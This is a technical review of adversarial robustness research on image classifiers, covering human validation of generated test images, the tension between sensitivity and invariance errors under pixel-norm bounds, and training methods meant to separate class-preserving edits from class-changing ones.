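Maryam and colleagues also treat disagreements between assessors differently from Riccio and Tonella's earlier study. They write that they excluded images on which assessors disagreed, but their validity percentages still include those images in the total. The 22 valid house numbers are 23% of all 95 failures, so an image that one person accepted and the other rejected lowers the percentage. Riccio and Tonella removed such images from the total. If they had kept them, Sinvad's validity on house numbers would have been 67% instead of 90%, because assessors agreed that 67 of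 the original 100 images were valid.

The published table does not separate the images that both people rejected from those they disagreed on, so some of the other 73 house numbers may have been valid but hard to read. The true validity rate could therefore be well above 23%, although this would not change the four confirmed failures.

### Newer attempts to keep the class

Truncation, which makes generated images more typical, is one way to reduce the loss. In the tests by Merabishvili and colleagues, the gain on MNIST, from 44% of images accepted as examples of their source class to 80%, was the largest of three datasets:

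| Dataset | No truncation | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

These rates are imprecise because each setting had only 25 images. For the two main MNIST results, the 95% confidence intervals are about 24% to 65% without truncation and 59% to 93% at ψ = 0.6. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried five fixed levels of truncation, and the best of several small samples tends to look better than it is. The two assessors settled disagreements by discussion, so the results don't show how often they first disagreed.

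Truncation may help mostly by improving the picture from which the search starts. The program showed people only images that were very similar to their starting pictures, so when people rejected an image, its starting picture was probably already a poor example of its class. Truncation also reduces variety. A score for how much the accepted MNIST images differed in appearance fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6.

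Weissl and colleagues tried to control the edit more precisely with HyNeA, which leaves a diffusion model unchanged and attaches a second network that adjusts the model's intermediate results. HyNeA first generates a picture of the intended class. It then calculates a loss that combines the pixel distance from this original picture with a measure of how far the classifier is from predicting a chosen wrong class. After each attempt, it works out how every generation step affected the loss, adjusts the attached network slightly, and generates the picture again.

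On ImageNet, this took HyNeA an average of 17 to 25 attempts, depending on the classifier, while the older generator Mimicry took about 2,500. The pixel distance makes HyNeA less likely to change the object, but doesn't guarantee that the image keeps its class. The genetic search by Maryam and colleagues has no such safeguard.

Weissl and colleagues showed people images from HyNeA, Mimicry and the diffusion generator from Maryam and colleagues' study, which they call GIFTbench. Participants rated each image's realism and said whether it contained the intended class.

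| Generator | Images shown | Class kept | Realism (0 to 1) | "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 78.7% | 0.750 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 4 | 46.3% | 0.438 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 20 | 28.7% | 0.388 | 7.5% |

HyNeA has a large advantage over Mimicry, and its images also looked more realistic. The comparison with GIFTbench is much weaker evidence because it uses only four images, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears. In their own study, Maryam and colleagues found that 109 of the diffusion model's 160 pizza and teddy bear failures (68%) kept their class at the larger noise setting. The two studies used different classifiers and questions, but four images are too few to show that the true rate is as low as 46%.

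HyNeA's own rate is also uncertain. Weissl and colleagues showed each person one of two sets of pictures, and received 11 usable responses for one set and 9 for the other. Agreement between people was only fair, at 0.336 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The question named the intended class, which may have encouraged people to see it, but they still did not confirm the class in about a fifth of their judgements.

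### The human ceiling on CIFAR-10

Norm-bounded benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, three human raters labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the classifier got wrong. On average, they gave about 64% of these images the original label, while GPT-4 gave 44% the original label.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the whole benchmark by assuming that people would also be right about the 7,371 images the classifier got right. This assumption gives 90.46% for the average rater and 85.31% for GPT-4. If the estimate is correct, a classifier that labeled these images exactly as people do would still be marked wrong on nearly 10% of them.

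The figure is an upper estimate, because people would probably disagree with the original label on some of the 7,371 images they never saw. It also comes from only three people, who knew the project and the dataset. They had to choose one of the ten classes even if they recognised nothing, so some of their answers were guesses.

The attack did not cause all of the shortfall. The raters also labelled the unaltered versions of the 2,629 photographs, and their accuracy on the attacked versions was 25% lower on average. Whether that means percentage points or a relative fall, they must have got roughly 300 to 400 of the unaltered photographs wrong, which accounts for at least 3 of the nearly 10 percentage points missing from the human score. Many of these photographs are hard to label, and the classifier also got about 6% of the full test set wrong without any attack.

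The classifier's score of 73.71% was a record when the study appeared. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison scored 75.28%, still about 15 points below the human estimate. The newer model's score and the human estimate are not strictly comparable, because an attack makes different images for each classifier and people might find another set easier or harder.

Images that lost their intended class partly explain why scores fall short of 100%, but not why the classifier does worse than people. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 images they considered invalid, the classifier's score rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, and the gap stayed at about 17 points. Most of the classifier's remaining failures are on images that people can still recognise.

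Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a similar limit by training classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitting a curve to the results. The curve levels off near 90% accuracy under attack, even assuming unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic training images. The match with the human estimate may be partly a coincidence, because the curve extends far beyond any classifier they trained and uses results from a slightly weaker attack than the one that produced the images people saw.

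### Was the classifier wrong about the images that changed class?

Of these five studies, only the one by Bartoldson and colleagues compared the classifier's answers with the new classes that people saw. The classifier agreed with most of the human raters on 39% of the invalid images. That is about 284 images, or 11% of the benchmark's 2,629 reported errors.

None of the four studies of test generators made this comparison. In the results from Maryam and colleagues, 543 of the 1,177 valid images had lost their intended class. The classifier may have named the new class correctly in any number of those 543, so the number of real errors among the valid images could be anywhere from 634 to 1,177. For the diffusion model's house numbers, the range is 4 to 22.

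For most of these images, the real errors could be counted without new labelling. Riccio and Tonella asked people to name the digit or CIFAR-10 class they saw, as did Maryam and colleagues, and both teams published their data. Comparing those answers with the classifier's predictions, image by image, would show which errors are real. In the truncation and HyNeA studies, people judged only whether the original class was present, so someone would have to look at the rejected images again and say what they show.

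## Why robustness to small changes can hide real ones

A norm bound is meant to guarantee that an edit keeps the true class, so a classifier can safely learn to ignore any change within the bound. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no bound measured in pixels can do this properly. A small bound leaves the classifier open to sensitivity errors on larger edits, while training with a large one produces invariance errors, which the usual tests count as correct answers.

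### Why a bound is either too small or too large

A distance is aligned with the oracle if every image of the same class as x lies closer to x than any image of another class does. With c again standing for the true class:

if c(x₁) = c(x) and c(x₂) ≠ c(x), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

Pixel distance is an unreliable measure of whether an image's true class has changed. Moving a handwritten 3 slightly to one side leaves it a 3, but can change more pixels than the 20 that turned a 3 into a 5.

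The argument also uses ε\*(x), the size of the smallest edit that gives x a new true class. It has four steps:

1. Let x₂ be the closest image to x that people assign to another class. Its distance from x is ε\*(x).
2. Because the distance is misaligned, some image x₁ still shows the original class but lies farther from x than x₂ does.
3. Suppose the training bound is below ε\*(x). Both images then lie outside it. Training never required the classifier to give x₁ the original class, so it may make a sensitivity error there.
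4. Suppose the bound is above ε\*(x). Now x₂ lies inside it. A classifier that labels x correctly and never changes its answer within the bound must give x₂ the class of x, which is an invariance error.

With a small bound, a classifier can make an error but might still get x₁ right for other reasons. If the bound is large and the classifier achieves the robustness it was trained for, an error is certain.

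For example, suppose each input has two measurements and people classify it as positive or negative by the sign of the first alone. For the point (0.5, 0), ε\* is 0.5. A bound of 0.4 around this point does not protect (0.5, 3), which has the same class. A bound of 0.6 includes (−0.1, 0), which belongs to the other class. Protecting (0.5, 3) would take a bound of 3, which would include a large region of the other class.

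The value of ε\* also varies between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2019 that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, so the same bound can be too small for one digit and too large for another.

The same conflict appears in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an edit with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible when they added it to the original. Replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry gave a similar pair at size 22. A classifier that ignores every edit of that size will miss the pineapple, but one that reacts to some of these edits may react to the noise.

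This happens because the ℓ2 norm adds up changes over the whole picture. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 change of 19 can shift every colour value by about 12 steps out of 255. It can instead shift the values in a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 1% of the picture, by half the full range. Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect the problem in any dataset with small objects, which a small ℓ2 change can cover up.

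In an earlier pair from Jacobsen and colleagues, the class-changing edit was the smaller one. It removed a tennis ball from a photograph, leaving a strawberry, and had a size of 23.2, while the other edit was nearly imperceptible but had a size of 24.3. The researchers acknowledge that this example is ambiguous, because the original photograph showed both objects.

### Why a better distance is hard to find

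An aligned distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Someone who had such a distance could store one labelled example of each class and give any new image the label of the closest example. Alignment guarantees that the closest example belongs to the correct class, so this nearest-neighbour classifier would never be wrong.

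The proof also works in the other direction. Anyone with a perfect classifier can define a distance that is aligned with the oracle by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same class and 1 if it does not.

The definition is very strict, however. It requires a photograph of a black poodle to be closer to every other dog photograph, including a white terrier seen from behind, than to any photograph of a cat. Even a distance that perfectly matched people's sense of visual similarity would probably fail to meet it. The proof rules out a perfect replacement for pixel distance, but one that handles most edits better could still be useful.

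### How an over-robust classifier can score well

The certified MNIST classifier ignored real changes of class, repeating its original answer on nearly all the edited digits, yet it did well on the standard test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the images in a dataset and all the images that people can label.

A classifier can fit its training data while ignoring every change up to ε only if training images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, some image would lie within ε of two training images from different classes and need both labels. This condition is easy to meet on MNIST because the digits are centred and upright, and most of their pixels are close to black or white. Even unlimited digits like these might never include the grey, half-erased ones that an attacker can make.

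To do well on new test images, the classifier also needs features that predict the class and withstand large changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues call these features overly robust when they predict the class in the dataset but not in the wider task. One example is the number of pixels brighter than half the full range. This count is fairly informative about whether a digit in MNIST is an 8, but presumably not very informative across all the ways of writing digits. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 hardly affects the count, because a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6.

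They study the idea in a model with two classes. A hidden variable z is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 2 features. The constant k controls how noisy the less important features are. The table compares the wider world (k = 100) with a cleaned-up dataset (k = 1.1).

| Feature | How it depends on z | Matches the true class in the world | Matches the true class in the dataset |
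|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | z/2 | 100% | 100% |
| x₂ | z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, otherwise −z | 50.5% | 95.5% |
| x₃ to x_{d+2}, added together | Each is random, with mean z/√d and variance k | 54% | 83% |

The oracle uses only the sign of x₁, so no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the true class. Cleaning the data doesn't change x₁ but makes the other features much more informative, as happens when a dataset excludes unusual images. In general, the dataset has k = 1 + α for a small α, and a small fraction δ of its labels are wrong.

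In their first result, on sensitivity, Tramèr and colleagues state that the most accurate classifier on this dataset agrees with the oracle at least 1 − δ of the time, but that changing each feature by around 1/√d can reduce that agreement to zero. With 10,000 weak features, each change is only around 0.01, but changes in the same direction add up to a large total.

The proof has a gap, though, because if the labelling mistakes are random, the most accurate classifier uses x₁ alone, and small changes cannot fool it. The weakness appears if the classifier relies on the many weak features instead, for instance because x₁ is hard to learn, an alternative assumption that Tramèr and colleagues mention.

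The second result, about invariance, does not depend on that assumption. Leaving aside the wrong labels, a classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is right at least 1 − α/2 of the time, or at least 95% when α = 0.1. It keeps this accuracy under any change of up to 0.99, because reversing the sign of x₂ takes a change of 1. But an attacker can reverse the sign of x₁ with a change of just over 0.5, which changes the true class but not the prediction. With changes of up to 0.99, the attacker can make the classifier disagree with the oracle on every input.

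By the usual score, this second classifier is accurate and extremely robust, but on images from outside the dataset it would be right only about half the time, even without an attack. The test set cannot reveal the problem because the same cleaning process produced both the training and the test images.

### Larger training bounds and data augmentation

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training one network design with ℓ∞ bounds from 0 to 0.4. The next table shows accuracy under attack, measured against the original labels.

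| Bound used in training | Accuracy under attack at 0.3 | Accuracy under attack at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

On the digits whose class had changed according to human raters, the order reversed, and networks trained with larger bounds agreed with people less often. The same happened with networks trained under an ℓ1 bound, which limits the total size of all pixel changes. As that bound rose from 5 to 15, accuracy against attacks on up to 25 pixels rose from 41% to 65%, while agreement with people on the ℓ0 class-changing edits fell.

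These comparisons are more convincing than the earlier ones between different defences because the design stays the same and only the training bound changes. The earlier results depended partly on the choice of undefended network.

Excessive invariance also extends further beyond the training bound than robustness does. A network trained at 0.3 is robust at 0.3 but has almost no robustness at 0.4, whereas a network trained at 0.2 already did worse than an undefended one on class-changing edits of 0.3 and above. Even training bounds below 0.1 reduced agreement with people. The four-step argument cannot explain this, because few edits that small are likely to change a digit's class. Overly robust features are a better explanation, since a network that relies on them will also miss changes well beyond its training bound.

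Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the comparison with their own networks. Adversarial training at 0.3 raised accuracy under ordinary attack from 0% to 88.9%. On digits that Tramèr and colleagues had edited by hand, the networks' agreement with people fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Accuracy on unaltered digits also fell, from 99.9% to 96.2%, but that is too little to explain the fall in agreement. The researchers trained the networks independently but reused the original study's images for the test.

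In the two-class model, one remedy is for a developer who knows that x₂ and the weak features should not matter to randomise them during training, which forces the classifier to use x₁. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues used data augmentation, or training on altered copies that keep their class. For each digit, their program tried ten random combinations of small rotations and shifts, searched for the worst pixel changes within the bound for each combination, and trained the network on the most damaging result.

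Networks trained this way matched people's labels more often on class-changing edits of size 0.4. They were also less robust to large pixel changes. This is a good sign because some of those changes alter the digit, and a classifier should not be robust to them. But the networks trained with large bounds still matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did. Rotating or shifting a digit barely changes its number of bright pixels, so this augmentation would still let a network use at least that overly robust feature.

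### Are the classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that classifiers can be robust without losing accuracy, because the classes in real datasets are far apart. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual bound |
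|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| House numbers | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures for house numbers and for Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row, the distance between classes is more than twice the usual bound.

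Yang and colleagues prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an attacker can change each image by up to r. The classifier measures how far an image is from the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An image of a cat starts at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

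They blame the loss of accuracy in practice on training methods that don't generalise well. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, often helped. With one training method, it raised accuracy on attacked images of house numbers from 54.4% to 62.4% and also improved accuracy on unaltered ones.

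The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but a training program still has to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that the program may fail, even for problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and a program can learn a perfectly accurate one.

A more basic reply is that a dataset does not contain every image people can label. Yang and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest image of another class in the dataset, whereas ε\*(x) is the distance to the nearest image that people would assign to another class, whether or not the dataset includes it. Tramèr and colleagues assume that people can label many images that would never appear in the data, including those made by an attacker.

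On MNIST, the two distances are very different. Half the smallest distance between training images is about 0.37, so by the proof a classifier could be perfectly robust to changes of 0.3. But when a researcher edited digits by hand within a limit of 0.3, people saw a different digit in 26% of the edited images. The classifier from the proof would give all of those images their original labels, making an invariance error on each one while still getting a perfect score on the usual test.

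CIFAR-10 has a similar gap. Half the smallest distance between its images of different classes is about 27/255, but Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Sharif and colleagues in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about the class. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label after changes of 8/255. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130, yet edits of size 30 were enough to move most people's answers away from the original class.

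Yang and colleagues recognise this limit, writing that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on all possible images, and that some dogs may look like cats but rarely appear in clean datasets. Their result is a good argument against the claim that robustness within the usual small bounds must reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but it does not show that a robust classifier will detect when an edit changes the class. An over-robust classifier can fit a dataset because the gaps between the classes are wide.

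### Evidence beyond handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers resisted large pixel changes. They expected the same conflict to appear in other tasks once researchers could train strongly robust classifiers for them.

The closest later test is in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024), which used a diffusion model to make small class-changing edits to CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers. Each step pushed the image towards the new class while pulling it back towards the original. For each dataset, the program made 200,000 edited images from 10,000 originals.

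Adversarially trained networks did very poorly on images edited to change their true class. Networks trained with a larger ℓ2 bound were more likely to keep an originally correct label after the edit had made it wrong. The networks also had more trouble with unaltered training images that needed only a small edit to change class. An image's distance from its edited versions accounted for 39% of the variation in the networks' confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on house numbers.

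Tramèr and colleagues predicted this pattern, but no people labelled the images. Yeats and colleagues used ordinary classifiers to confirm the new class, and those classifiers can react to details that people don't notice. If an edited cat still looks like a cat to people, the robust network's unchanged label is correct and the ordinary classifier's new label is wrong. A human study of the same images would help show whether the class really changed. Yeats and colleagues tested one network design and one kind of attack, and they report that their method sometimes failed on house numbers.

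Backgrounds may be a natural example of overly robust features. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with ordinary ones. They pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of random classes. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 9.7% in relative terms for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for one adversarially trained with a large ℓ2 bound. Nine of the ten classifiers trained with an ℓ2 bound lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones, but only five of the ten trained with an ℓ∞ bound did.

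Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model. An ℓ2 bound limits the total size of the attacker's change, so if a classifier uses the background as well as the object, the attacker has to divide that change between them. An ℓ∞ bound limits each pixel's change separately, so the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount. Using the background then helps only if it differs so much between classes that the allowed change cannot hide the difference.

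These tests show that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on features that don't define the class. They don't measure invariance errors directly, because they changed only the background. A direct test would replace the object and keep the background.

For much larger changes, the effect of adversarial training depends on the network. Balasubramanian and colleagues made blends from one photograph and two images resembling other classes. On these blends, adversarial training raised ResNet-50's average confidence in the original class but lowered DeiT-S's from 0.68 to 0.59. The adversarially trained DeiT-S was also less confident about the original photographs. Relative to their confidence on those photographs, the DeiT-S versions with and without adversarial training were about equally invariant.

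Adversarial training can reduce one kind of invariance. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to make two images of different classes produce nearly the same scores in a robust network. Such pairs are common in ordinary networks. A robust network can still miss a real change of class, because its scores can change noticeably while the highest one still belongs to the original class.

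For photographs, excessive sensitivity may still be the larger problem at current training bounds. Gaziv and colleagues compared people with an ImageNet classifier trained at an ℓ2 bound of 3, using perturbations designed to disrupt the classifier's answers. The perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as often as the classifier's. Over much of that range of strengths, the classifier's answers were shifting away from the original class while people still saw it.

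## Training methods and perturbation limits that separate the two kinds of edit

Ordinary adversarial training gives every altered image the label of the original image, which is wrong if the alteration changed the true class. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training produce some images that no longer fit their labels.

Addepalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at limits of 8/255 and 16/255, and the larger limit lowered accuracy on unaltered images with both training methods. With basic adversarial training, that accuracy fell from 81.12% to 64.93%, while accuracy under attack at 16/255 rose from 15.77% to 26.73%. With TRADES, which trains a network to give similar predictions for an image and its altered copy, accuracy under attack at 16/255 also fell, from 19.27% to 10.10%, even though the network had trained for attacks of that size.

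Researchers have tried keeping class-changing images out of the training data, relabeling them, and replacing the norm bound with a limit that excludes them. Each approach needs a substitute for the oracle that determines an image's true class.

### Making training images that keep their class

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2020) changes only the attack that produces the training images. An ordinary attack lowers the network's probability for the original class, p_y, as far as it can. On an adversarially trained network, this tends to add features of another class to the image. In one of the paper's examples, a ship becomes hard to tell from an airplane at a perturbation limit of 16/255 and turns into an airplane at 32/255.

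Their attack is supposed to change pixels that all classes share. It maximises

L = −(1 − α) log p_y − (α / (K − 1)) Σ_{k≠y} log p_k

where K is the number of classes and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is the ordinary attack. The second term grows when the other classes become less likely, which discourages the attack from drawing one of them. The network then trains on the altered image with its original label.

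The formula does not identify shared pixels, and the attack may preserve the class mainly because it is weaker. To increase L, the attack lowers the network's score for the original class when p_y, the probability the network gives that class, is below 1 − α, and raises the score when p_y is above 1 − α. With α = 0.3, the attack lowers the score at a probability of 0.5, but at 0.9 it raises the score and makes the network more confident in the correct class. At α = 1, networks were more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. A network trained with α = 1 had 32.44% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under an ordinary attack.

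Smaller values of α gave modest gains on CIFAR-10. The table shows two existing training methods with and without the new attack. MART is similar to TRADES but gives more weight to images that are harder for the network to classify. PGD and C&W are standard attacks, both limited to perturbations of 8/255.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD attack | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 85.97% | 57.32% | 54.38% |
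| TRADES, new attack (α = 0.1) | 84.60% | 58.22% | 54.97% |
| MART | 83.70% | 58.46% | 53.28% |
| MART, new attack (α = 0.3) | 81.93% | 59.59% | 51.57% |

The best α also grew with the training limit. For networks tested at 8/255, it was 0 after training at 4/255, 0.2 after training at 8/255 and 0.4 after training at 16/255. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger edits change an image's meaning more and need more correction. But a network trained at 16/255 and tested at 8/255 might also do better because its training attack was weaker.

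Human labels for the training images could help decide between these explanations, but Lee and colleagues provide only example images. They also score every test against the original labels, so the results don't show whether their networks respond better when the true class changes.

### Giving altered images a mixed label

Addepalli and colleagues keep some images that may have changed class and alter what the network learns from them. Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, works as follows for a final limit of 16/255:

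1. The limit starts at 4/255 and rises gradually. Up to 12/255, the network learns to give each altered image the same prediction as the original, on the assumption that people still see the original class.
2. Above 12/255, training alternates between two kinds of image.
3. For the first kind, which should keep its class, the attack maximises the classifier's loss minus λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ). LPIPS is a perceptual distance, which compares two images by a neural network's internal features instead of their pixels. The network again learns to repeat its prediction for the original.
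4. For the second kind, which may have changed class, an ordinary attack makes a large change δ̂, and the program trims it to the current limit to give δ̃. The network's prediction for x + δ̃ should then match the mixture α f(x) + (1 − α) f(x + δ̂), where f gives the class probabilities.

According to the main text, α increases during training, but according to the supplement, it falls from 1 to 0.8. The supplement's version is more plausible because α = 1 gives the ordinary target, which is where training should start.

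Suppose the network gives a photograph 90% for "frog" and 10% for "deer", and gives the heavily altered version 20% and 80%. With α = 0.8, the target is 76% frog and 24% deer. This trains the network to be less certain about "frog" but still to favor it over "deer". Any class that gets more than 62.5% on the unaltered photograph keeps more than half of the target, even if people clearly see a deer in the altered version.

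Step 4 uses the network's own prediction in place of the oracle. If the altered image no longer shows a frog but the network still predicts one (an invariance error), the target repeats the error. If the image still shows a frog but the attack has changed the network's prediction, the target gives some weight to the wrong class. The mixture therefore helps only when the network already responds correctly to the change.

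Addepalli and colleagues defend this choice with a simple model in which an attack on a robust classifier must alter the feature most closely tied to the true class. Their argument assumes that a robust classifier relies on the same feature as people. In the two-class model of Tramèr and colleagues, a classifier can instead be robust by relying on a feature that people ignore.

The perceptual distance has a similar weakness. An ordinary network's features could not separate the two kinds of image, so Addepalli and colleagues calculate LPIPS from an averaged copy of the network they are training. If that network's features barely change when the true class changes, the distance will be small and the method will treat the image as class-preserving. Their proof that a large enough λ always preserves the class assumes that every change of class greatly alters a robust network's features, which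 rules out the invariance errors the method is meant to prevent.

Testing at 16/255 is also difficult, because a gradient-based attack on a robust network may change the image's true class. The researchers' main test at this limit therefore uses two attacks, Square and RayS, which use the network's outputs but not its gradients. These attacks are less likely to change the true class, but they need 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image, which is too slow for training. The next table compares the method with AWP, the strongest earlier method the researchers tested, on their largest CIFAR-10 network.

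| Test | AWP | Oracle-aligned training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.36% | 85.32% |
| Standard set of attacks, 8/255 | 56.17% | 58.04% |
| Square and RayS, 16/255 | 30.87% | 35.31% |
| Standard set of attacks, 16/255 | 23.11% | 26.57% |

The new method is more accurate under every attack and almost equally accurate on unaltered images. However, an experiment on a smaller network suggests that the two special kinds of training image don't explain the gain at 16/255. When the researchers removed both the mixed label and the perceptual distance, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.24% to 77.16%, but accuracy rose from 31.16% to 32.01% under the Square attack at 16/255 and from 22.73% to 24.93% under a gradient-based attack. The two components seem mainly to recover accuracy on unaltered images.

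Lower accuracy under the gradient-based attack could be a good sign if the attack changed the true class of some images and the network correctly recognized the new class. The scores can't show whether this happened because they use the original labels. Results on high-contrast images give some indirect support for this explanation. A change of a given size is less likely to alter the class of these images, and the method's advantage over AWP was larger on them. But Addepalli and colleagues did not test the network on images that people had assigned to a new class.

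### Training on class-changing images with human labels

Rauter and colleagues used people as the oracle. They asked ten people to label 500 digits that the program by Tramèr and colleagues had edited, and trained networks on the most common label for each digit. They tested the networks on 100 digits with small perturbations (ε = 0.3) and 100 that Tramèr and colleagues had edited by hand.

| Training | Ordinary digits | Small perturbations | Hand-edited digits |
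|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then class-changing | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then class-changing | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial and class-changing together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the two kinds of edit in sequence undid much of the earlier adversarial training. Training on both together, with 1,000 newly attacked digits and the same 500 class-changing ones in each round, gave a better compromise. The human labels reduced the harm from adversarial training, but no network was better than the ordinary, undefended one at recognising the new digit in hand-edited images.

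The best training method depends on ψ, the share of attacks that use class-changing edits. Average accuracy is ψ times the last column plus (1 − ψ) times the column before it. Combined training does best when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.90. Adversarial training alone does best below that range, and ordinary training does best above it.

These figures are rough because each test has only 100 images and the results fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, the combined network reached 87% on small perturbations and 76% on hand-edited digits, but using test results to pick the best round makes a method look better than it is.

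The last column also overstates how often the networks detected a change. The 100 hand-edited digits are presumably the 50 that Tramèr and colleagues edited at each of two perturbation limits, and raters agreed on a new digit for only about 57 of the 100. A network could match people's answers on some of the others by giving the same answer as before the edit.

Labels supplied by the editing program were far worse than human ones. Training with them reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 7.9% on unaltered digits and 25.9% on hand-edited ones. Rauter and colleagues say these were the labels of the starting images. The drop in accuracy would be easier to explain if they were the digits the program was trying to draw, because many of its edits fail and leave the original digit visible, so those labels would often be wrong.

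Human labels correct only part of the training data. The newly attacked digits keep their original labels, even though some edits within ε = 0.3 change the digit people see. People cannot easily also label these images, because the attack produces new ones in every round.

Jacobsen and colleagues earlier proposed a training loss to reduce invariance errors without such labels. Rauter and colleagues point out that Jacobsen's group did not report how the loss affected robustness to small perturbations.

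### A limit that depends on direction

A norm bound treats all edits of the same size alike. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* instead measures how far an edit moves an image towards known images of other classes. The measure, called projected displacement, needs a stored set of training images, 50 from each class. For an image x and an edit δ, it is

d(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (β‖x̃ − x‖)

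Here x̃ is a stored image of another class, u is the unit vector pointing from x to x̃, and ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves x in that direction. The constant β is ½, so an edit scores 1, the suggested limit, when it moves x halfway towards a stored image.

For example, suppose each image has two measurements. Image x is at (0, 0), and the stored images of other classes are A at (4, 0) and B at (0, 10). Half the distance from x is 2 for A and 5 for B. The edits in the table all have size 3 under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

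| Edit | Score towards A | Score towards B | Projected displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5, over the limit |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6, allowed |
| (−3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0, allowed |

No norm bound can separate these edits. The halfway point is only a guess at where the class changes. If people already see A's class at (1.5, 0), the edit that leads there scores 0.75, and the limit allows it.

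An exact version of the measure uses the real distance to the class boundary and considers every direction that leads to another class. The paper proves that a perfect classifier never changes its answer within a limit of 1 under this version, which removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy. But finding the real boundary requires knowing the true class of every possible image, so the practical version uses stored images instead.

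The paper compares the measure with norm bounds and with DreamSim, a neural network tuned to match human judgements of similarity. The next table gives results for one photograph of a lionfish. The first edit replaces it with a photograph of another class, and the others distort it strongly in ways the paper treats as preserving its class. The paper uses the limits in the table to separate low scores from high ones.

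| Edit | ℓ∞ (limit 0.5) | Projected displacement (limit 1) | DreamSim (limit 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

Projected displacement handles noise and blur much better than ℓ∞ does. It wrongly excludes the brighter, foggy and snowy pictures, probably because making a picture whiter moves it towards every bright photograph in the stored set. A higher limit would not solve this, because completely replacing a picture with a stored one may score as little as 2, which is lower than the snowy pictures score.

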